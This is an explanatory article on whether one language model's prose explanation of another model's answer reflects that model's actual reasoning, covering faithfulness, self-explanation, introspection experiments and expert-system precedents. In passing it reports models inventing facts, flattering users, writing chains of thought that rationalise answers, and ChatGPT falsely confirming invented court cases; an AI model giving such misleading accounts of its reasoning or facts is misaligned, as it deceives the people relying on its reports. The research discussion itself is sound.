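# Using one language model to explain another model's answers, and what such explanations can and cannot show

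## What it means for one model to explain another's answer

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Companies and researchers use these models to sort documents, answer questions about them and advise on decisions, and the people who receive the answers often want to know the reasons. One way to provide them is to give the question and answer to a second language model, which explains in ordinary prose why the first model gave that answer. The *target model* is the model whose answer needs explaining, and the *explainer model* writes the explanation. The *source text* is the input that the answer is about, such as a passage or case description.

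Using one model to explain another's answers predates present-day chatbots. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses designs in which an extra "generator" component, trained on example explanations, produced a text to accompany a model's decision. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes early research in which general-purpose language models wrote such texts for the predictions of other machine-learning models. Prose has since become a common form of explanation, especially among people who do not build language models. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) examined about 2,000 papers that interpret language-processing systems. Nearly half of the papers from outside natural language processing used explanations in prose, and few explained a model's internal parts.

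### Two classifiers and one explanation

Suppose two sentiment classifiers, which label reviews as positive or negative, both answer "positive" for the review "The plot drags, but the acting is excellent and I would watch it again". Model A considers the whole review, weighing the slow plot against the acting and the reviewer's wish to watch the film again. Model B answers "positive" whenever a review contains the word "excellent" and "negative" otherwise. An explainer model receives the review and the answer, and writes that the reviewer praises the acting and would watch the film again.

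That sentence describes the review correctly whichever model gave the answer. As an account of what produced the answer, it is roughly right for model A but wrong for model B, in which the wish to watch again played no part. A *text-level* explanation identifies what in the source text supports the answer, and a *process-level* explanation identifies what in the target model caused it. The word "because" can introduce either kind. For example, "The answer is positive because the reviewer praises the acting" can mean that the praise justifies the label or that the praise caused the model to give it.

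The difference shows when the text changes. Given "An excellent cast, and I still walked out after an hour", model A answers "negative" and model B answers "positive". A reader who took the earlier explanation as a description of how model B works would have expected model B to answer "negative".

Calderon and Reichart define explaining as extracting insight into some mechanism of the system and communicating it to the people concerned in terms they understand. An explainer model does communicate, but whether it has extracted any insight from the target model depends first on what information it had about the target.

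### What an explainer may receive

In rising order of information about the target model, an explainer may have:

1. The input and the answer, which in the example means the review and the word "positive".
2. The target's written reasoning as well, as in Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation on how a second model summarises the reasoning of the company's Claude models.
3. Many pairs of inputs and answers, or *feature attributions*, numbers for how much each part of the input moved the output, which Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had a language model rewrite as a sentence.
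4. The target's *activations*, the lists of numbers a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fed to language models trained to answer questions about them.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) similarly ranked the methods in their survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, by the information each one uses, from "black-box" methods that only run the model on inputs to "white-box" methods that use all its weights and operations. They called their order approximate, and the order of the list above is approximate too. A page of the target's reasoning that omits whatever determined the answer may be less useful than a hundred plain answers. An explainer with only the first item cannot tell model A from model B, since it would receive the same material from both.

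Giving the explainer better material does not guarantee a better explanation, because the explainer still has to turn that material into readable sentences. Madsen and colleagues describe a trade-off between highlighting words in the input and writing an explanation in sentences. Sentences can use abstract concepts instead of only pointing to particular input words, which makes the explanation easier to understand but may make it reflect the model's behaviour less accurately.

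### Faithful and plausible

Two words from Jacovi and Goldberg separate the qualities at stake. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people. It is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's answer. Neither quality brings the other with it, as two explanations of the film-review answer show:

| Explanation of the answer "positive" | Plausible? | Faithful to model A? | Faithful to model B? |
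|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer praises the acting and would watch the film again | Yes | Mostly: it omits the slow plot, which model A also weighed | No |
| The review contains the word "excellent" | Barely: it sounds like a poor reason | No: it gives one factor among several | Yes |

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that training an explainer on examples of good human explanations mainly makes its explanations plausible and does not guarantee that they are faithful to the model's reasoning. They considered a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the judge's trust in it has legal consequences.

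Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical diagnosis. A layperson may find an explanation full of technical terms convincing, while a doctor spots bad reasoning or an invented finding in it. They add that people explain the same decision in different ways, particularly in tasks that require judgement, such as identifying hate speech. Scoring a model's explanation by how closely it resembles one person's therefore penalises other good explanations.

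### Why faithfulness has no direct measurement

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this doesn't work for faithfulness, because anyone who knew the model's reasoning well enough to mark an explanation right or wrong would not need the explanation. For the same reason, researchers have no correct explanations with which to train or grade an explainer. Correct labels for the task don't help either, because an explanation of a mistaken answer can be as faithful as an explanation of a correct one, and scoring against those labels rewards explanations that describe what the model should have done.

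Researchers also cannot conclude that an explanation is faithful just because it helps its users. To illustrate this, Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see the highlights soon get better at deciding when to trust the model, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its decisions.

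That leaves indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that those then in use relied on three assumptions. The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. This assumption can fail, since two programs can sort a list with different algorithms and always return the same result. The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation should not change when a trivial edit to the input leaves the answer unchanged. The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

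The erasure test relies on the linearity assumption. In this test, a researcher deletes the words that an explanation ranks as important and checks whether the answer changes. If the researcher deletes "excellent" from the film review, model B switches to "negative", which supports the explanation that names that word. Model A can still use "I would watch it again" and may well keep its answer of "positive". But the deletion leaves the ungrammatical text "the acting is and I would watch it again", and a model's response to such text may reveal little about its response to the original.

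Herrewijnen and colleagues explain why all three assumptions are doubtful for large language models. The same model can return different answers to the same prompt, so a single run proves little about its reasoning. Removing a comma can change the output, so far fewer inputs count as similar for the model than for a person. Some models keep predicting a sentiment after a researcher removes every word that expresses one, apparently by relying on what they learned in training. This test may still be informative, because if an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation was probably wrong.

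The tests also give inconsistent results. One study in Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trained models to do better on one measure of whether their written reasoning was faithful, then scored them on others. The gains did not consistently carry over, which is evidence against the idea that the measures all track a single property. Explanations remain hard to check even with access to the target model's internals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns activations into prose, and acknowledges that nobody can check the prose directly because nobody knows beforehand what an activation encodes. The accompanying paper, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore uses an indirect standard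 to train the tool.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses information, so there will always be some input on which it disagrees with the model. Since nearly every method would then fail a yes-or-no test, they proposed judging faithfulness by degree, for a given task or a given set of similar inputs. In the film-review example, the explanation is faithful enough to model A on reviews whose praise clearly outweighs their complaints, but it misleads on a review where a dull plot decides the verdict. The explanation is not faithful to model B even by this graded standard.

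### Who writes the explanation, and when

Explanations in prose can come from three arrangements, which people easily confuse because the finished texts look alike. In notation adapted from Sun, let *x* be the input, *y* the answer and *z* the explanatory text, let *p* be the target model and *q* a different model, and read "∼" as "drawn from":

- Outside explanation: y ∼ p(y | x), then z ∼ q(z | x, y)
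- Self-explanation after the answer: y ∼ p(y | x), then z ∼ p(z | x, y)
- Reasoning before the answer: z ∼ p(z | x), then y ∼ p(y | x, z)

An *outside explanation* comes from a model other than the target, and a *self-explanation* from the target itself. When either appears after the answer it is *post-hoc*: the answer already exists, and the process that writes the explanation is not the one that produced the answer. Whatever such a text contains, it cannot have caused the answer. (Madsen and colleagues use "post-hoc" more broadly, for any method that explains a model after its training, as opposed to models that are interpretable by design.)

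Herrewijnen and colleagues urge caution about trusting a model's explanation of its own answer more than another model's explanation. They argue that a language model writes its explanation the same way it writes everything else and has no record of the earlier computation to consult. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, likewise warn that the explanations models give on request are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision. They also propose a hypothesis of *privileged access*, which has to be tested by experiment: a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them.

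Unlike a justification written afterwards, reasoning written before the answer, or *chain of thought*, can affect the answer, because the model generates the answer with that reasoning in its context. Hong and Roth tested both orders when they questioned models about Wikipedia passages. In one condition the model answered and then justified its answer from the passage, and in the other it reasoned step by step before answering. Writing the reasoning first does not guarantee that it affects the answer. A network may compute its answer from the input alone and produce a chain of thought that merely leads up to it, and Sun notes that a coherent trace can be a rationalisation of this sort.

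Commercial products combine these arrangements. Claude models reason in text before they answer, but according to Anthropic no setting shows users the raw reasoning. Users can instead see a summary written by a different model, which the reasoning model never receives. The summary may misreport the reasoning, and the reasoning may not be what led to the answer.

### Three views of what such an explanation is worth

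Some critics hold that an outside explanation of this kind is about the text and therefore does not explain the model. Others reply that readers need reasons in the text because they can weigh them as arguments. Herrewijnen and colleagues make this case for self-explanations, but insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. A different standard is that an explanation's value lies in what it lets an observer predict about the model's answers to related inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this standard into a test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

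## The case that such explanations describe the text and not the model

A little probability theory makes this case precise. As before, let x be the input and y the answer. Let E be the explanation and M the target model, which produced y. The reader wants to know how M works but cannot inspect it. The argument has four steps.

1. The explainer receives x and y and nothing else about the target. It draws its text from p(E | x, y), the probability of each possible explanation for this input and this answer. M does not appear in that expression.
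2. The target can therefore affect the explanation only through its answer. If two targets give the same answer to the same input, the explainer is in the same position both times: p(E | x, y, M) = p(E | x, y).
3. By Bayes' rule, someone who already knows x and y has no reason to change their beliefs about M on reading E.
4. In the notation of information theory, I(E; M | x, y) = 0. The left-hand side is the average amount, in bits, by which reading E reduces uncertainty about M for someone who already knows x and y.

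Suppose a reader thinks model A and model B are equally likely to have labelled the film review. Both would answer "positive", so the answer leaves the odds even. Suppose also that, whichever model answered, the explainer cites the acting and the wish to watch again in 90 attempts out of 100, and the word "excellent" alone in the other ten. Then neither explanation changes the odds, even though the second happens to describe model B exactly.

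If "superb" replaces "excellent", model A still answers "positive", but model B switches to "negative". A reader who took the usual explanation to describe the classifier would predict "positive" for both, which is right for A and wrong for B. The correct prediction about A is not evidence that the explanation drew on any information about A, because the explainer would have written the same sentence about B.

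The zero in step 4 refers only to the information the explanation adds to the answer. The answer carries some information about the target model, since it rules out every model that would have answered "negative", and an explanation can pass that information on to someone who has not seen the answer. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and the function the model computes, and an explainer that has seen only one value of that function has very little information about it.

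### Checking whether an explanation depends on the model

A version of this problem has also appeared in tools for explaining image classifiers, even though those tools had access to the model. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps that several methods produced for a trained network with the maps they produced after the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal, but two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps as before. Their output looked much like that of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. The maps still seemed reasonable because people expect a bird classifier to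 rely on the edges of a bird.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from this that users should reject an explanation method if its invariances, the changes to the model or data that leave its output unchanged, are incompatible with their task. For example, a method that ignores the model's weights cannot help anyone debug the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the details, reporting that Guided Backpropagation passed when the tasks were designed to remove confounding factors, but kept the principle that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it.

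An explainer that sees only the input x and the target's answer y would appear to pass a careless version of the test, in which the target's weights are randomized. Random weights often change the answer, and a different answer brings a different explanation. A fair version keeps the answer fixed and replaces the model that produced it. The explainer then receives the same x and y, so the distribution of its explanations cannot change, and no experiment is needed to show this.

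*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) connects the same requirement to an older one in the philosophy of science, Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 condition that an explanation must have testable empirical content. On a causal reading, that content is a set of claims about what would happen if the thing explained were different. "The reviewer praises the acting" has testable content, but that content is about the review, so anyone can check it without running the classifier. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models that explain people's choices. Such a model may predict the choices well and write persuasive reasons for them without explaining them, because an explanation must also be right about what the particular decision-maker would have done if things had been different.

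### Whether the argument holds when a model explains itself

The best-known statement of the sceptical view, *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024), is about self-explanation. Sarkar distinguishes two kinds of text that people call explanations. *Mechanismal explanations* represent facts about how a model produced its output, and are generated by a procedure that draws on the model's structure, training data, weights or behaviour. *Exoplanations* look like explanations and answer the question "why?", but have no such grounding. Sarkar uses the prefix "exo-" because they come from outside the output they are about.

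Sarkar argues that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the model simply runs again and generates another likely continuation. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change or even improve the answer, but the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer. As an example of the harm, Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were, though it had no better access to the facts than when it invented them.

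The argument depends on a condition, which Sarkar states explicitly, that the model cannot access information about the prediction process when it writes the explanation. An explanation written without that information cannot reflect it. An outside explainer that has only x and y meets this condition by construction. Whether a self-explanation meets it is an empirical question, because the model that answered also writes the explanation. The explanation then comes from p_M(E | x, y), which depends on M, so step 2 fails.

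In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can retrieve facts about its earlier processing that the text does not contain. While the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, they added a pattern of activity to its middle layers. The pattern was associated with one of nine concepts, such as death, music or bread. They fixed the wording of that turn in advance and removed the pattern before asking about it. The transcript was therefore the same whichever concept they had used, so an outside reader could only guess which one it was.

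Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes 3.17 bits. With the most favourable of 24 prompts, the probabilities the researchers read from one of the model's late layers carried 1.66 bits. They almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Most of this signal faded in the last few layers, before reaching the output, and with no background information in the prompt the model nearly always denied that anyone had injected a concept. An artificially planted concept is also very different from the ordinary causes of an answer. Still, the experiment shows that Sarkar's condition does not necessarily hold for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed findings on the separate question of whether models in practice explain themselves better than outsiders do.

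Even if a model has access to its own representations, its explanation of an answer may not be faithful. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a further computation produces the explanation, and that this computation may infer a plausible story from the answer without using the representation behind it. Suppose researchers know that some feature changed a model's answer, but the model's explanation omits it. The second computation may have ignored the feature or used it without naming it, and researchers cannot tell which from transcripts alone, however many they collect.

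It is also not enough for I(E; M | x, y) to be above zero, because an explanation can reveal which model wrote it without showing how that model reached its answer. For example, two language models might explain the same answer in different styles, one formal and one chatty. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter condition, *grounding*, which requires a model's description of an internal state to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.

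Herrewijnen and colleagues take up Sarkar's argument and add two more reasons for doubting self-explanations. The first is that asking a model for an explanation may alter its decision. An outside explainer that works afterwards avoids this problem because the target never sees the request. The second reason, which also applies to outside explainers, is that language models invent facts, flatter their users and have biases, any of which can produce a coherent but misleading rationale.

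### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

An explainer that has studied many of the target's answers can still misstate how the target works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticises building a second, simpler model, such as a short list of rules, to imitate a "black box", a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because if the simple model matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original. A simple model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are can trust neither model.

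An explanation model can agree almost perfectly with the original and still misdescribe its computation, because two models can make the same predictions from different features. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, an imitation could reach similar predictions by using race. Its explanation to a defendant would then be "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black", even though the original model did not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and claimed that COMPAS did too. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not appear to be linear, and may not depend on race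 beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

This is the film-review problem on a larger scale. The usual explanation also matches Model B's answers on many reviews, because people who praise the acting and want to see a film again often call something in it "excellent". The explanation and the answers differ on reviews that contain the word or the praise but not both.

Rudin's criticism applies unevenly to language models that explain in prose, which were not its subject. A researcher can compute how often a rule list agrees with the black box it imitates. An explainer model that has seen one answer has no such record, and its prose yields no predictions until somebody interprets it, as the observers do in the test by Mayne and colleagues. In that respect, the criticism applies more strongly to prose explanations than to the models Rudin discusses. The argument from the 10% is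 weaker. It assumes that users cannot tell where the errors lie, but an explanation might be reliable for a known class of inputs, which is the graded standard that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed.

However, it is unclear how far such a local guarantee extends. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single simplified explanation stays faithful to a model under every distribution of inputs. An explanation can look accurate because the inputs on which it fails are rare. A modest shift towards those inputs exposes the error, even though the model has not changed. For example, an explanation tested on professional film reviews could fail on teenagers' posts.

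Rudin proposes replacing black boxes with models that people can read directly. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from data like this, with a modest number of meaningful columns, but a model that reads free text has no obvious three-rule substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg add that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs checking. Researchers regarded attention, the component of a network that weights some words more than others, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

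Rudin would call imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Calderon and Reichart's survey defines a natural language explanation as a system's justification of its own prediction, which excludes text that a generative model writes about another model's predictions.

### Explanations that are true anyway

An outside explanation can be true even if all four steps are correct. The usual explanation of the film review is roughly true of model A, and an explainer that knows how such models usually behave might often write true explanations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives a simple example from self-description. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

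Psychologists found the same pattern in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which women read a long file on a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, including her academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then reported how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Separate observers read only a one-line description of each detail and judged how it would influence the ratings.

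The participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects for intelligence, and the observers' guesses correlated .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports correlated −.31, .14 and .11 with the true effects, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared theories about what influences such judgements. Those theories are right about intelligence, where everyone expects good academic credentials to matter, but wrong when the real influence is unexpected.

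Their further conclusion, that people have little or no access to their own reasoning, is disputable. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that similarity between participants and observers is confounded evidence for it. People with real access would also agree with well-informed observers whenever the common theory was correct. This dispute does not affect the observers' results, which are what matter for outside explanation. Without access to anyone's reasoning, the observers were very accurate when the cause was the expected one and useless otherwise.

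An explainer model is in the observers' position. Suppose 95 of every 100 sentiment classifiers in use resemble model A and five resemble model B. An explainer that always describes model A will be right about the 95 and wrong about the five that an auditor needs to find, and its explanations will not show which five they are.

The equation I(E; M | x, y) = 0 holds for a reader who already knows everything the explainer knows about models in general. A reader without that knowledge can learn from the explanation that a classifier is probably of the usual kind, so for that reader the information is above zero. But this is a fact about classifiers as a group, and the explainer would have given it for any classifier in the group that gave the same answer.

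### What more answers would change

The argument also assumes that the explainer is given only one answer. A second input can be enough to distinguish the two classifiers, as the review by the viewer who walked out after an hour did. An explainer that also has the second review and its answer has evidence against one of the two accounts, so its explanation of the first answer can depend on which classifier gave it. Feature attributions and activations can also help, because they can differ between models that give the same answer.

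If D is the whole collection of inputs and answers that the explainer receives, a weaker form of the equation holds: I(E; M | D) = 0. The explanation adds nothing for a reader who has studied all of D and drawn every conclusion from it. Few readers will have done so, and the rest can learn a good deal about the target from a sentence that correctly summarizes a thousand answers.

A finite collection of examples is consistent with many models. For example, a model C might behave like B except on reviews longer than 500 words, which it processes as thoroughly as A does. No number of shorter reviews would let the explainer distinguish B from C. The explainer needs inputs chosen to reveal the difference, and choosing them requires some idea of what the difference might be.

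### Evidence about the model, and usefulness

An explanation that is useless as evidence about a model can still be useful in other ways. Even with one answer, the equation describes an ideal reader who has already noticed everything in x, which real readers haven't. If the source text is a 60-page contract and the answer is that the tenant may leave early, an explainer that finds the relevant clause saves the reader hours of work, and the reader can check the clause without trusting either model.

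Sarkar accepts this, noting that when a language model writes a spreadsheet formula, users need to understand the formula far more than they need to understand the network that wrote it. He proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer, labelled as arguments.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, thinks even that disclaimer concedes too much. Choi argues that it is wrong to equate explaining with tracing a mechanism, as people do when they say language models cannot explain themselves. People who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer, and a person who replies does not report the activity of their neurons either. This objection concerns Sarkar's use of the word "explain" and does not affect the four steps.

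## The case that readers need reasons found in the text

Defenders of text-level explanation can accept all four steps of the sceptical argument. They hold that people who ask "why?" are usually asking about the review, the contract or the patient, and that even a perfect account of the target model's computation would not answer their question. Engineers reached this view decades before today's language models, while working on systems whose reasoning they could read step by step.

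### Expert systems and the line of explanation

An *expert system* solves problems using knowledge, often in the form of rules, that its builders took from human specialists. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, was one of the first to explain its actions. It kept a record of the rules it had applied and used it to answer doctors who asked why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. These process-level explanations were faithful because the program took them from its own record.

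Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that such traces suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem-solving task that produces a *line of explanation*, which can differ from the system's *line of reasoning*. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, wrote that the explainer can present a different and simpler route to the same solution if the system's strategy is too complicated for a user. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, built a tool that reconstructed possible lines of reasoning that might justify whichever parts of a plan the user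 questioned, without relying on the trace.

Wick also describes a distinction between *decision explanations*, which give the steps taken to solve a problem, and *world explanations*, which concern things such as how the heart works. A text-level explanation is a world explanation because it is about the review or the contract.

This approach was based on how human experts explain their solutions. Wick notes that experts cannot recall many details of how they solved a problem, so when asked, they combine what they do remember with other knowledge, for example from textbooks. He suggests that this freedom to draw on other knowledge may be part of why human explanations are so good. But a person who reconstructs a judgement can be wrong about what influenced it, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants were.

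Reconstruction can also test the conclusion. Wick proposes that a system could become more confident in a hypothesis if several problem-solving methods support it, and that trying to justify a learned rule might expose exceptions that the learning process missed. The test is better if the explanation uses different steps from the original reasoning, because repeating those steps would repeat any mistake in them. An explainer model provides a weaker check, since it starts from the answer and is usually told to support it.

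The comparison with expert systems has limits. Wick's explainer looked for plausible connections between observed elements of the system's reasoning, whereas an explainer model that is given only the input and the answer has none of the reasoning in between. An engineer who distrusted the simplified account of an expert system could also go back to the trace, but nobody has an equally readable and complete record of how a neural network reached an answer.

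### Justifying a label and rationalising a move

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) gave the two kinds of explanation new names in *Generating Visual Explanations*, a paper on image classifiers. They contrasted *introspection* explanations, such as "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", with *justification* explanations, such as "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". They chose to generate justifications because they thought these might be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision systems work.

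They required a justification to be true of the particular image and to mention features that distinguish the species from others. A caption describing a large bird on the water, with a white neck and a black back, meets only the first requirement, because it also fits a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species meets only the second, since it may mention features that the photograph doesn't show.

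Their system drew each sentence *w* from p(w | I, C), where I is the image and C the species that the classifier had predicted. Training combined two objectives. One rewarded the system for reproducing sentences that people had written about the birds. The other gave each generated sentence the reward

R(w) = p(C | w),

which is the probability that a second classifier assigned to the correct species after reading only the sentence. Mentioning the red eye therefore earned more than mentioning the water. The sentence generator did use image features from a layer of the bird classifier, but neither objective rewarded it for describing how the classifier had chosen its label. The people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds and had no label to explain.

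Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) found in *Grounding Visual Explanations* that systems with this design could mention a feature because it is typical of the species, even when it is absent from the image. This problem is separate from faithfulness. They added a "phrase-critic" to catch these errors. It splits a candidate sentence into phrases such as "red beak", uses another model to find the region of the image that best matches each phrase, and scores how well the phrases fit. They trained it to score true descriptions above slightly altered ones, such as a description with "red head" changed to "black head". The critic does not require information about how the bird classifier works.

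*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) proposed explaining a machine's behaviour as if a human had performed it, and stated that such an explanation need not accurately reflect the machine's real decision-making. The test case was the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses traffic and a river. Twelve people talked aloud while playing, which produced 225 pairs of actions and remarks. The researchers turned these into a grammar that generates typical remarks, then trained a translation network on its output. For each move, the network received the move itself and the state of the game before and after it.

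On three versions of the game, the network's remarks matched the appropriate rule of the grammar 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. These figures measure whether a remark suits the situation, not whether it gives the agent's reason for moving. The network's only information about that reason was the move and the game.

In a second experiment, 53 adults watched three robots make identical moves. One robot voiced rationalisations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. Participants were most satisfied with the rationalising robot, but neither of the others offered a reason in words, and greater satisfaction doesn't show better judgement. One participant felt able to get into the rationalising robot's mind, although its remarks imitated those of human players. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that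 rationalisation gives up some accuracy for speed and may need to be supplemented by other methods where accuracy matters.

A system can also combine the two approaches. The one in *Attentive Explanations* (2016) answers questions about images and justifies its answers in writing. It also produces two maps of the image regions it attended to, one for the answer and one for the justification. If the maps highlight different regions, the justification may cite evidence the answer did not depend on, though attention is itself a doubtful guide to a model's reasoning.

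### Reasons, causes and ordinary explanations

Philosophers distinguish *normative reasons*, which count in favour of an act or belief, from *motivating reasons*, for which somebody actually acted or believed. Causes include reasons, but also things like tiredness and brain chemistry. A text-level explanation gives normative reasons. For example, a review's praise for the acting counts in favour of the label "positive" even if no classifier has ever processed the review.

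One argument for explaining machines at this level comes from Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*. A player can usually predict a chess computer's next move far more easily by assuming that it is trying to win, and asking what a sensible player would do, than by studying its circuits or program. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues applied this idea to automated decisions. They argued that people justify their own actions at the level of beliefs, aims and reasons, so demanding an account of a machine's inner workings would be a double standard. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), Zerilli argued that it is broadly right to give interpretable explanations without backing them up with a fuller account that is faithful to the network's computation, a practice critics had regarded as a failing of the field.

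Dennett's support is conditional. He justifies the intentional stance by the predictions it delivers, and when they fail, he advises looking at how the system was designed. Treating model A as a reader who weighs praise against complaints predicts its answers well, but treating model B the same way gives a wrong prediction for the review by the viewer who walked out. By Dennett's own standard, model B therefore needs a different explanation.

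Choi defends the same level of explanation by comparing a model's activations to a person's neurons. On this account, a model's justification, like its answer, is correct when it fits the structure of the subject matter. The ability to explain is then part of knowing the subject, and the model doesn't need a separate ability to observe itself.

The comparison with neurons and the sentence about "filter 2" make the alternatives look more extreme than they are. A process-level explanation can be as readable as any justification. "This classifier answers 'positive' whenever a review contains the word 'excellent'" mentions no activations, and a layperson can understand it immediately. People often explain their own conduct this way too. "I was annoyed with him" is a claim about what moved the speaker, and it can be false. So readers' preference for explanations in terms of content does not show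 whether they want the content that supports the answer or the content that produced it.

People are also held to the reasons they give. If a judge cites a tenant's ill health in one case, lawyers expect the judge to consider ill health in the next. An outside explainer's sentence doesn't constrain the target model in this way, because the target model never receives it.

Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) drew on philosophy and psychology to describe what people expect of an explanation. Explanations are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why the review is positive usually means "instead of negative", and a reader who means "instead of mixed" needs to hear about the slow plot as well. Explanations are also *selective*, giving one or two causes out of very many, and *social*, in that the explainer leaves out what the listener already knows. *Properties and Challenges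 of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) illustrates the last point with "He wears shorts because he is in Malta", which assumes the listener knows Malta is warm.

Language models produce explanations of this human kind without special training. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three people rate GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions. The explanations were often selective and often contained illustrations, but the raters rarely judged them subjective or misleading. However, Miller's findings concern the form of an explanation, and an explanation of what caused the model's answer can also be selective and contrastive, as in "It answered 'positive' and not 'negative' because of the word 'excellent'." His survey is therefore a strong argument against giving people a list of activations, but a much weaker one for giving them reasons that the model may not have used.

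Another argument, made by Baum and colleagues in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is that someone must be answerable for decisions made with AI, which often requires a person to take the final decision. To be fully responsible, that person must understand enough about the decision, and so needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, especially when disagreeing with it. Reasons are suitable explanations because the person can weigh them against their own. Suppose a recruiter prefers one candidate and the software recommends another. A list of the second candidate's relevant experience helps the recruiter to reconsider. But Baum and colleagues ask for an explanation of the recommendation, and if a separate explainer compiled the list from the application alone, the recruiter still cannot tell whether the software relied on the candidate's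 postcode.

### What the reader wants to do

Whether reasons in the text are enough depends on what the reader intends to do with them. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, make this point about transparency in general: developers need to debug models, users need to know how far to rely on them, and people affected by a decision may need to know their options for recourse. For explanations of single answers, the purposes separate as follows:

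| The reader's purpose | What the reader has to find out | Does a text-level explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the answer is right | Whether the source text, taken as a whole, supports it | Yes, if the reader can check the reasons and look for contrary evidence |
| Learning the subject | How to answer such questions | Yes, if the explanation is correct |
| Contesting a decision | Whether the decision was justified, and what led to it | With the justification, but not with what led to it |
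| Predicting the model's other answers | What the model responds to | Only if the model relies on the usual reasons |
| Repairing the model | What caused the mistake | Very little |

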